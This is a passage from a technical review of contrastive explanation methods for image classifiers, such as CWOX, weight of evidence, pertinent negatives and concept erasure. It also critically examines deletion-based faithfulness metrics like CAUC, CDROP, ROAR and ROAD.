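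The method closest to CWOX uses the *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that people tend to explain in small steps. For example, a doctor might say that a fever rules out a cold and leaves bronchitis or pneumonia, and that chills then point to pneumonia.

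Their procedure starts with all the classes, keeps a subset that contains the prediction, and explains why the model favours that subset over the rest. It repeats this with the classes it kept until only the prediction is left. In their medical example, the first step explains why a model favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second explains why it predicts flu rather than another viral disease.

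For evidence $e$ and two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

The left side is the log-odds after observing the evidence. The first term on the right is the log-odds before observing it, and the second is the weight of evidence. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight of evidence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, however rare flu is.

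The next table applies this to the photograph of a cello and a guitar. It assumes that all 1,000 classes start with the same probability and uses CWOX's confusion clusters as the subsets.

| Step | Kept | Ruled out | Log-odds before | Weight of evidence | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top five classes | The other 995 | −5.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Cello, violin | Acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar | −0.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
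| 3 | Cello | Violin | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Step 2 compares two classes with three, so the odds start at 2 to 3. The photograph multiplies them by about 10, which gives roughly 7 to 1.

Steps 2 and 3 address the same questions as the two stages of CWOX. The prior log-odds are constant, so they don't affect the gradient that Grad-CAM uses. With Grad-CAM, each CWOX stage therefore shows approximately where in the photograph the weight of evidence in the corresponding step comes from. But the stepwise method explains only the predicted class, so it drops the guitars and the banjo after step 2, whereas CWOX then shows what distinguishes them from one another.

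The choice of subsets matters here as much as it does for CWOX. If no natural grouping exists, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest picking the subset with the highest score, which is its weight of evidence minus a penalty that favours splitting the classes in half. Narrowing a thousand classes to one then takes about ten steps. If all classes have the same prior probability, this rule always keeps the classes that are most probable given the image, for a given subset size. It could therefore never drop "acoustic guitar", ranked second, while keeping "violin", ranked fourth, so the user would never see "cello" contrasted with "violin" alone. Taking the subsets from a confusion tree would make that contrast possible.

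The totals in the table require only the classifier's probabilities. Dividing a total among regions of the photograph is much harder, because it requires knowing how probable each region would be if the picture showed a cello. A classifier estimates the reverse, the probability of "cello" given the picture, so the method needs a second model of what pictures of each class look like. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, trained one for handwritten digits, using squares of 7 by 7 pixels as the regions. In their example, the squares that favoured {4, 9} over {3, 7} covered strokes that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7. The 2021 paper still describes the method's use on images as limited.

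A pair of heatmaps is therefore more practical and more detailed for photographs. The weight of evidence is better suited to data whose features already have names, such as "fever". Each named feature then gets a number for how much it counts for or against each hypothesis, and these numbers add up to the total.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the 2021 version on ten machine-learning practitioners, using a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven correctly answered questions about why the model had not predicted certain categories, and one participant said the steps were like a "story of how the prediction was made". Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and some of the more experienced participants distrusted the automatic grouping of the categories. The study had no control group, and the researchers chose questions that only stepwise explanations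 could answer precisely. The results show that practitioners can use such explanations, but not that these explanations help them understand a model better than a single-step contrast does.

### Evidence for a hypothesis the user picks

Many decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, whose earlier survey supplied much of the case for contrastive explanations, argued for an alternative called *evaluative AI*. The system need not recommend anything, but it can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over another.

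CWOX already does part of this, since it treats the top classes as a shortlist and gives each a heatmap. But it shows only supporting evidence, so a blank area on the "cello" heatmap could be neutral or count against "cello".

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the framework experimentally, using the weight of evidence to generate arguments for and against each hypothesis. Participants who saw these arguments made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also showed slightly more under-reliance than those who received a recommendation, meaning that they more often ignored help they should have used. The experiments measured decision-making, which can improve even if people don't understand the model better.

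*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's version for images. The user uploads a close-up photograph of a patch of skin and selects a hypothesis about skin cancer. The tool finds concepts in the image that people would recognise, and gives their weight of evidence for and against the hypothesis. Provided that the concepts are named accurately, they show what the model detected, which a heatmap does not.

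### What has to be absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains a classifier's label by what the input contains and what it lacks. Doctors reason in a similar way. A cough, a cold and a fever are compatible with both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that gets the same label on its own. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the label. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of strokes that still looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

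To find a pertinent negative for an image $x_0$ with label $t_0$, the method searches for an addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$$f(x_0,\delta)=\max\Big\{[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0}-\max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

The function $f$ falls as another class's score rises relative to that of $t_0$, and stops falling once that class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary digits, and penalises results that don't look like digits. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

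The search for a pertinent positive may use only strokes already in the image, and the classifier must give those strokes alone the original label. The contrast comes from a separate search, so it does not build on this result.

In all three of the researchers' datasets, every pertinent positive kept the label and every pertinent negative changed it. This is to be expected, because the search looks for strokes that have these effects. The settings also affect what counts as minimal. For a handwritten 2, the search without an autoencoder returned a small piece of the tail as the pertinent positive. With the autoencoder, it returned a thicker tail and much of the curve, at the same level of confidence.

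Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 88.2% of the explanations from LRP and 86.6% of those from LIME. The difference between the pertinent positives and LRP is about one invoice in 45. The experts judged whether an explanation was a suitable reason for the label, not whether the network had used it.

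The main advantage of a pertinent negative over a heatmap is that it can show a feature that is missing from the input. It draws the line missing from the 3, while a heatmap can at best mark where the line would be. A pertinent negative is a counterfactual explanation in Xie and colleagues' sense, so it is easy to check. If the features have names, the explanation can also include the name of the missing one. For example, one invoice was classified as low risk partly because the vendor was not in a high-risk country.

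The search uses whichever class is easiest to reach as the foil, so a user can't ask for a contrast with "violin". The method also needs a clear meaning for "absent". In the digit images, a black pixel means no stroke. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common or median pixel value as absence, but they didn't test this, and it seems a poor fit for a cluttered photograph. Researchers later built a version that changes learned features of the image instead of pixels.

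### Patterns for a class, then for a pair

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) explains what a network responds to when it predicts a class in general, whereas a heatmap covers only one photograph. The method takes up to 60 photographs to which the network gives that label, rightly or wrongly, and collects the activations in a hidden layer that count towards the class. Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces these to six recurring patterns, or *concepts*. The user sees small crops of photographs in which each pattern is clearest.

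To test the six concepts, Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked one crop for each into a single picture and ran the network on it. With the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, the network predicted the intended class for 941 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many of those crops could have come from photographs of the class itself, so the researchers repeated the test using only crops from photographs that the network had labelled as something else. The network still predicted the intended class for 710 classes. The six crops for "basketball", for example, came from pictures labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball.

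This is good evidence that the six concepts together are enough to produce the label, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them in ordinary photographs. Herdt and Otero Baguer point out that the combined pictures also work as adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. The result also depends heavily on the layer. At an earlier layer, where they think the crops may be easier to interpret, the stricter test succeeded for only 300 classes.

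Explaining each class separately has the same problem as the two heatmaps for the screwdriver and the syringe. For a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the crops for Alaskan malamute and Siberian husky both showed mostly dogs' noses, eyes and ears. To contrast the breeds, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two breeds' hidden activations. They then gave more weight to activations far on the malamute side and extracted six concepts again. The model gave the new stacked crops a malamute probability of 0.50, up from 0.14.

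The new malamute concepts included grass and what looked like the tops of human heads. To test the effect of the heads, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into 60 photographs that the network had labelled husky. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Pasting in black pixels instead gave 0.342 for "husky" and 0.189 for "malamute", so covering part of the photograph doesn't explain the rise for "malamute". But the person came from a photograph labelled malamute, so other traces of that photograph may have contributed.

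The concepts show that people count towards "malamute", which a pair of heatmaps for a husky photographed alone could not have revealed, but they don't show whether this mattered in any particular photograph. The contrast is also unreliable for some pairs of classes. When the researchers shifted ResNet50's hidden activations from one class towards another, using randomly chosen pairs and the best of ten shift sizes, the label changed in only about a third of cases.

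Users still have to name the concept from the crops, and they can get it wrong. For a network that examines tissue samples, some crops seemed to show islands of a skin tumour. But the artificial images that Herdt and Otero Baguer generated to match the same concepts showed the edges of the islands at particular angles.

### Comparing two similar photographs

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), from the University of Bamberg, uses concepts to explain how a VGG16 network classifies individual photographs as teapots or vases. For a photograph of a teapot, the method finds the vase photograph that the network represents most similarly. It ranks the 512 channels of a late layer by their relevance to each prediction and deletes those that appear in both lists. The explanation is then that the picture shows a teapot because it contains certain concepts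 and lacks others, though ideally the single word "spout" would be enough.

In practice the explanations are much longer. The researchers split the ranked concepts into four groups, each with a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation contained about 17 concepts for the most relevant group, then 40, 78 and 100 for the others. The researchers conclude that more relevant concepts give simpler explanations. But much of this follows from how the groups are defined, since it takes fewer strong concepts than weak ones to make up a quarter of the relevance.

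The robustness results are mixed. Turning the photographs upside down significantly changed the length of explanations only for the least relevant group, whereas adding noise changed it for all four. The paper is inconsistent about whether noise made explanations shorter or longer. Length is also a weak measure of robustness, because an explanation could still contain 17 concepts after every one of them had changed. Each concept is only a channel in the network until someone names it, which is optional in this method, and a list of 17 unnamed channels is less useful than a heatmap.

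### Minimal sets of named concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start with a list of 150 to 300 concept names. They use CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space, to turn each name into a direction in that space. A linear map connects this space to the hidden layer of the classifier they want to explain. They can then erase a concept such as "harbour" from the classifier's representation of a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

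One of their three erasure methods replaces the representation $z$ with

$$r=z-CG^{+}(C^{\top}z-t)$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept directions, $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C^{\top}C$, and $t$ lists the strength each concept should have afterwards. That strength is zero for the erased concepts and unchanged for the rest.

An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Suppose "harbour" alone is enough for the prediction "ship", and so are "sea" and "mast" together. Changing the prediction requires erasing at least one concept from each of these sets, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, mast}. Each kind of explanation can be worked out from the other in this way.

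Checking every combination of hundreds of concepts would be impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the classifier's prediction from the original class to another. They report evidence for this in their models, which distinguish ten classes. The assumption seems less safe for similar classes. If "strings" supports "violin" more than "cello", restoring it could change the prediction from "cello" to "violin".

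The researchers looked for explanations shared by many photographs with the same outcome, such as all the cars that a network classified correctly. In each of the four cases they discuss in detail, under at least one of the erasure methods, five or fewer explanations covered every photograph. Sets of one or two concepts covered more photographs than larger sets. But a single photograph can have thousands of valid explanations, which makes it easier to find one that many photographs share. When the researchers mixed in photographs with other outcomes, the same explanations covered a much smaller share, which partly answers this objection.

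Of these designs, this one names the important feature most explicitly, and it can also name features that are absent. For some ship photographs, the contrastive explanation combined the presence of "bay" with the absence of "countryside". But its contrast is less specific than a contrastive heatmap's. Erasing the concepts only has to change the prediction to some other class, so the explanation doesn't show why the answer was "ship" rather than "plane".

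The names are also uncertain. Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Most explanations were at least partly plausible, but one of the most common for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier may rely on something irrelevant, or the direction that CLIP associates with "sausage" may respond to some other feature of the photographs. Canizales and colleagues suggest that inaccurate linear maps could be why VGG19 had the least plausible explanations. A heatmap for the "sausage" direction would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it covered the hull, then probably the word was wrong and the classifier was responding to the ship.

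## Measuring contrastive faithfulness by deleting pixels

A heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent the classifier. The bottom of the body could plausibly distinguish a cello from a violin, but ResNet50 may be using something else. *Contrastive faithfulness* is how well a heatmap identifies the pixels that the model uses to prefer one class to another. Xie and colleagues measure it by deleting the most salient pixels and running the classifier again, extending an older test for single-class heatmaps.

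### The deletion test for one class

The test goes back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and Petsiuk and colleagues popularised a version of it together with RISE. A researcher ranks the pixels of a photograph by saliency, deletes them from most to least salient, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels deleted. A small area under the curve counts as good because it means the heatmap ranked the pixels the classifier needed near the top.

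Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road under them, a heatmap that marks the road should score well.

Deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value. They had found that blurring small regions was not enough, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

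This test doesn't use a foil, so a heatmap for "cello" scores better for marking the neck of the instrument even if the neck supports "violin" equally.

### Adding the foil

Suppose an image $x$ has $n$ pixels, and let $x_{[r,n]}$ be the image after the $r-1$ most salient ones have gone. For a fact $c$ and a foil $C'$, which can be one class or several, Xie and colleagues define the contrastive score

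$$s(r)=P(c\mid x_{[r,n]})\,\big(1-P(C'\mid x_{[r,n]})\big)$$

The score falls when the fact becomes less probable or the foil becomes more probable. A good contrastive heatmap should make both happen quickly.

Contrastive heatmaps contain many pixels with a value of exactly zero, which have no meaningful order. The test therefore uses only *salient pixels*, meaning those with at least half the heatmap's maximum value ($\delta=0.5$). With $n_\delta$ for their number, the first measure is the area under the curve of the contrastive score, or CAUC:

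$$\mathrm{CAUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n_\delta}s(r)$$

Smaller values are better. Heatmaps differ in how many salient pixels they have, and areas over different numbers of pixels aren't comparable, so Xie and colleagues stop at the smallest $n_\delta$ among the heatmaps they compare. A heatmap's CAUC therefore depends on which other heatmaps it is compared with.

This leaves out some of the salient pixels in the larger heatmaps, so Xie and colleagues add a second measure, the weighted drop in contrastive score, or CDROP:

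$$\mathrm{CDROP}=\frac{s(1)-s(n_\delta+1)}{\log_2\!\big(1+\max\{n_\delta,\tau\}/\tau\big)},\qquad \tau=0.05\,n$$

The numerator is the fall in the score when all the salient pixels are deleted, and a larger CDROP is better. The denominator penalises heatmaps with large salient areas. It equals 1 when the salient pixels cover up to 5% of the image, 2 when they cover 15%, and about 2.6 when they cover 25%. Xie and colleagues argue that too many salient pixels distract the user, and they base the logarithm on the Weber-Fechner law, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. CDROP therefore combines a measurement of the classifier with an assumption about the person looking at the heatmap.

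### The cello against the violin

Xie and colleagues illustrate the measures with three Grad-CAM heatmaps for "cello" in the photograph of a cello and a guitar, with "violin" as the foil. The next table gives their pixel counts and CDROP scores. The other columns assume an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet50, so $n=50{,}176$.

| Heatmap for "cello" | Salient pixels | Share of image | CDROP | Size penalty | Drop before the penalty |
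|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 2,377 | 4.7% | 0.505 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| One-stage, variant A | 7,686 | 15.3% | 0.364 | 2.02 | 0.74 |
| Independent | 12,402 | 24.7% | 0.309 | 2.57 | 0.79 |

The penalty reverses the ranking. Before the penalty, the independent map has the largest drop and the two-stage map the smallest.

The two larger maps could not have had the highest CDROP, whichever pixels they covered. The intact photograph has a contrastive score of $0.839\times(1-0.021)$, or 0.82, and deleting pixels cannot lower the score by more than that. Dividing 0.82 by the maps' penalties of 2.57 and 2.02 gives a maximum CDROP of 0.32 for the independent map and 0.41 for the one-stage map, both below the two-stage map's 0.505.

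CAUC is fairer here because it compares the same number of pixels from each map. The two-stage map scores 0.023 and the other two score 0.033. Dividing by the share of pixels deleted, 4.7%, gives the average contrastive score during the deletion, which is about 0.49 for the two-stage map and 0.70 for the others. The two-stage map's top-ranked pixels are therefore more effective. Xie and colleagues also report that the probability of "violin" rises as those pixels are deleted, as it should if the pixels are evidence for "cello" over "violin".

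The number of salient pixels is fragile because it depends on the spread of a heatmap's values as well as on the ranking of its pixels. Squaring every value leaves the ranking unchanged, but a pixel then needs about 71% of the original maximum to count as salient, so fewer pixels qualify and CDROP changes.

The choice of layer can have a similar effect, because the finer layer in the second stage of CWOX can produce smaller bright spots even without any contrast between classes. Deleting the same number of pixels for every heatmap could avoid this problem. Williamson and colleagues did this when they tested CASE by deleting the top 5% of pixels.

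### When the foil hardly counts

If the foil starts with a probability near zero, the contrastive score is almost the same as the probability of the fact. For "cello" against "violin", the score and the probability of "cello" differ by only 2% before any deletion. A heatmap can then score well by covering the whole instrument. The following table compares two invented outcomes for this photograph.

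| | Cello | Violin | Contrastive score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | 0.839 | 0.021 | 0.82 | |
| Bottom of the body deleted | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Whole instrument deleted | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Deleting the bottom of the body turns a strong preference for "cello" into a slight preference for "violin". Deleting the whole instrument produces the larger drop, even though "cello" remains 40 times as probable as "violin".

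The score does partly reflect contrast. At the start of deletion, it falls by about 1.8 points if one percentage point of probability moves from "cello" to "violin", and by about 1 point if it moves to another class instead. The foil therefore affects the score most while the fact still has a high probability. CAUC includes the scores from these early deletions, while CDROP uses only the first and last scores.

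A measure based on the ratio between the two classes' probabilities would avoid the problem. The reproducibility review of Wang and Wang's work used such a measure, the second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, which doesn't change if both probabilities fall by the same proportion. Elisha and colleagues' contrastivity score, CCS, instead uses the difference between the two probabilities.

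Their experiments tested five explainers on two convolutional networks and three image collections. In all six combinations of network and collection, CAUC ranked the explainers in the same order as the ordinary deletion test. CAUC may still measure something separate that the same explainers happen to do well on, but these results give no evidence of it. CDROP ranked them differently, always placing Iterated Integrated Attributions third. That method, which combines gradients from several layers, came first on both other tests.

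The score also has little room to fall when the fact has a low probability. For "violin" against "cello", the intact photograph scores $0.021\times(1-0.839)$, or 0.0034, so even a perfect heatmap for "violin" can lower the score by at most that much. A heatmap for "cello" can lower it by 0.82. If each of the five top classes is the fact in turn, with the rest of its cluster as the foil, "cello" accounts for 87% of the total possible drop. An average over classes therefore mostly reflects how well a method explains the leading class. This is a problem for CWOX, which is meant to explain the other top classes too.

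*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem in object detection. Deletion scores there depend on how strong a detection was initially, so the paper groups detections by their initial strength and compares them only within each group. An evaluation of CWOX could likewise group the facts by their initial contrastive scores.

### The 2023 results

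Xie and colleagues tested four methods on 10,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set: independent maps, the two variants of the one-stage contrast, and the two-stage explanation. They used GoogLeNet and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM and RISE as base explainers. The foil for each top class was the other classes in its confusion cluster. The table gives CAUC in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths.

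| Measure | Network and base explainer | Independent | One-stage A | One-stage B | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUC (lower is better) | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 7.54 | 7.19 | 7.68 | 5.78 |
| | ResNet50, RISE | 5.18 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.08 |
| | GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM | 5.93 | 5.37 | 6.12 | 4.47 |
| | GoogLeNet, RISE | 3.36 | 3.12 | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| CDROP (higher is better) | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 6.84 | 7.01 | 5.22 | 8.21 |
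| | ResNet50, RISE | 8.19 | 8.35 | 7.01 | 8.97 |
| | GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM | 6.56 | 6.59 | 5.05 | 7.64 |
| | GoogLeNet, RISE | 7.68 | 7.73 | 6.32 | 8.32 |

The two-stage explanation scores best in every row. Its CAUC is 11% to 20% lower than that of one-stage A, and its CDROP is 7% to 17% higher. The gains are larger with Grad-CAM than with RISE. One-stage A improves CDROP by less than 3% over maps with no contrast. This fits the earlier calculation for the cello photograph, where the one-stage foil consisted mostly of labels for the other instrument.

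In Xie and colleagues' tables, CWOX-1sA beats CWOX-1sB in all eight rows, and CWOX-1sB loses to the independent maps in six. Their text, however, says that CWOX-1sA "is inferior to CWOX-1sB in all cases", and sometimes inferior to the independent maps as well. This is almost certainly a slip, because swapping the two names makes the sentence correct, and elsewhere they write that CWOX-1sA significantly outperforms CWOX-1sB.

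The paper calls the two-stage method's lead significant but gives no statistical test or margins of error for these averages. With 10,000 images, such consistent differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Their cause is less clear, because the two-stage method differs from one-stage A in its foils, its mask and its finer second-stage settings, and the experiment didn't vary these separately.

The experiment also tests fewer contrasts than its size suggests, because it includes a photograph's classes only until their total probability passes 0.95. A photograph with a probability above 0.95 for one class therefore has no pair to test, and the cello photograph would not contribute "cello" against "violin". Xie and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tested.

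GoogLeNet and ResNet50 were already old in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer networks. Elisha and colleagues applied CAUC and CDROP to the newer ConvNeXt but did not test CWOX.

### Comparing base explainers

Xie and colleagues also ran the two-stage method with four base explainers on 10,000 ImageNet images. The units are the same as in the previous table. The CAUC values are lower because they are computed only up to the smallest salient area among the four explainers, which is usually RISE's.

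| Base explainer | ResNet50: salient pixels | CAUC | CDROP | GoogLeNet: salient pixels | CAUC | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1,282 | 3.07 | 8.97 | 1,105 | 1.72 | 8.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 2,029 | 3.11 | 8.01 | 2,181 | 1.80 | 7.46 |
| MWP | 4,194 | 3.12 | 7.37 | 3,026 | 1.77 | 5.85 |
| LIME | 2,464 | 3.40 | 4.89 | 2,351 | 1.92 | 3.64 |

RISE comes first and LIME last on both measures, but on CAUC the top three are within 2% of one another for ResNet50 and 5% for GoogLeNet. The gaps in CDROP are wider, partly because of the size penalty. At MWP's average size on ResNet50, the penalty is about 1.4. Without it, MWP's drop would be roughly 0.10, ahead of the 0.09 for RISE, though this is only an estimate because CDROP applies the penalty to each heatmap separately. The penalty doesn't explain LIME's low score, because LIME's average map is too small to be penalized.

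Grad-CAM's published CDROP figures are inconsistent. They are 8.21 for ResNet50 and 7.64 for GoogLeNet in the comparison of methods, but 8.01 and 7.46 here, although CDROP shouldn't depend on which other heatmaps are compared. The differences don't affect any ranking.

The other inconsistency concerns the cello photograph. Xie and colleagues' supplement lists its CAUC with RISE as 0.0902, but the CAUC can't exceed 0.024 here, because the calculation covers 1,223 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, and the contrastive score never exceeds 1. The intended value was probably 0.00902, which would be the best of the four and would match the other results.

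RISE also has an advantage on deletion tests because it makes its maps by darkening parts of the photograph. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for linear models. If deletion sets a pixel to zero, RISE is one of four methods that achieve the best possible deletion score. If deletion adds random noise to the pixel instead, two other methods score best, both based on plain gradients. Xie and colleagues don't say what they replaced deleted pixels with, but if they used black, their test closely resembled the way RISE makes its maps.

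### Test pairs from the method's own clusters

The tests measure how well a heatmap separates a class from the rest of its confusion cluster. Only CWOX was designed to do this, because its second stage subtracts a map of exactly that foil, the other classes in the cluster. One-stage A subtracts a map of all the other top classes, and the independent maps have no foil.

Xie and colleagues build the clusters from the classifier's outputs before making any heatmap, so the deletion results don't influence which classes are grouped together. The pairs are also sensible to test because they are usually close rivals. If a user wants to know why the classifier scores "acoustic guitar" above "banjo" and "electric guitar", the results are good evidence that the two-stage heatmap gives a better answer than the alternatives.

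The results don't support the claim that two-stage explanations are more faithful in general. A test of each class against all the other top classes would favour the one-stage method for the same reason that the existing test favours the two-stage method. Running both tests would show what each method gains and loses.

The automated test also leaves out the first-stage heatmaps and measures only the contrast within clusters. It therefore doesn't show whether the heatmap for {cello, violin} finds the pixels that favour those two classes over the guitars and the banjo. The first stage affects the scores only through the mask it applies to the second, so the scores provide little evidence about the overall account.

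Pairs from another source would remove the advantage a method gets from being tested on its own pairs. Elisha and colleagues take the classifier's top class as the fact and the most probable other class from the same WordNet group as the foil. These pairs don't depend on a confusion tree, but they can make the test too easy when the group is broad. If the group is "stringed instrument", for example, the foil for "cello" would be "acoustic guitar", and a heatmap could do well merely by finding the right side of the picture.

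An even more useful experiment would test plain subtraction of two maps with the same foil and finer layer that CWOX uses. If subtraction scored as well as the full method, the gain would come from the choice of foil and layer. If it scored worse, the mask would account for some of the gain.

### Images unlike the training data

Deleting pixels leaves patches of flat colour in a photograph, and the classifier was not trained on such images. Its output may change because the image is unusual, whether or not the deleted pixels were important. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example from the reverse procedure, which gradually adds pixels to an empty canvas. If the visible region happens to be oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon.

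Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large the effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification remained, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

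Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most salient pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the saliency maps found the informative pixels.

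Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst ranking looked reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until the informative features began to be deleted. On real photographs, the three basic explainers they tested did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

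*GANMEX* (2020) adapts ROAR to contrastive maps. For each pair of classes, it takes images of the first class and removes the pixels that favour that class over the second. It does the reverse for images of the second class, then trains a classifier to tell the two classes apart. Testing all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes would require a classifier for each pair, but testing only pairs within confusion clusters would require far fewer.

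Because ROAR retrains, however, it tests a different network from the ResNet50 that CWOX is supposed to explain. If ROAR deletes the bottom of every cello, the new network can learn to rely on the strings, and its accuracy may stay high even if the original ResNet50 depended on the bottom of the body. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can have this effect.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. This is a particular problem for contrastive heatmaps, which are supposed to mark different places for different classes. If deletion always removes the bottom of the body from cellos and the middle of the strings from violins, the network can recognise the class from the shape and position of the hole. Better heatmaps could then lead to higher accuracy,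 which ROAR treats as a sign of a worse heatmap.

A later method, ROAD, addresses both problems. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted region leaks information about the class, and it replaced retraining with *imputation*, filling the holes with plausible values. The usual technique, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This makes the edges of the hole less visible, and the researcher can test the original network.

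ROAD still has a bias towards certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the tests. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though the blur filter has no access to the network and so can't add information about it. A different filter, which spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels, had almost the same effect.

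This is probably because blurring a map makes the deleted regions compact, and a compact hole destroys more of an object than the same number of scattered pixels. When half the area of each bird photograph was deleted and the network retrained, accuracy was 71% if the deleted pixels were scattered at random but 28% if they formed one random rectangle, although neither deletion used any information about the network. A ROAD test of CWOX could therefore favour heatmaps with the most compact bright regions, although the bias might be small among Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. Blurring gave inconclusive results for Grad-CAM in Song and colleagues' ROAR experiments.

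Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 explainers on ResNet50 by deletion score, using 11 ways of replacing deleted pixels, including black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. They found that the ranking depended heavily on the fill-in. They also found that the more effectively a standard fill-in removed information, the less the result resembled the training images.

Filling deleted regions with realistic content from an image generator can make a faithful heatmap look wrong. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a researcher deletes the snow, the generator paints new snow based on the rest of the picture, so the prediction stays the same and a heatmap that correctly highlights the snow appears to be mistaken. Similarly, if the bottom of a cello were deleted, a generator would probably paint it back in. For each network,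 Picard and colleagues instead create a fill-in image that produces no activation in the layer before the output. This gave a better trade-off than the standard choices but didn't eliminate the trade-off.

Part of their evidence is reassuring for CWOX. About 80% of the area under the ordinary deletion curve came from early steps, when the images still resembled normal ones. Deleting the salient pixels in the two-stage heatmaps also removes little of the image, on average about 4% with Grad-CAM on ResNet50 and less than 3% with RISE. CAUC stops at the smallest salient area in each comparison, so its deletions stay within this range. CDROP deletes every salient pixel, which is a quarter of the photograph for the independent "cello" map.

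The contrastive score also offers some protection. A strange-looking picture can lower the probability of "cello", but there is no general reason for the lost probability to go to "violin". The rise of "violin" in Xie and colleagues' example is therefore harder to dismiss as a side effect of deletion than the fall of "cello". It isn't conclusive, because cutting off the bottom of a cello also changes its outline, and the hole might make the instrument look more like a violin. CAUC and CDROP combine the two probabilities, so the published averages don't show how often the foil's probability rose.

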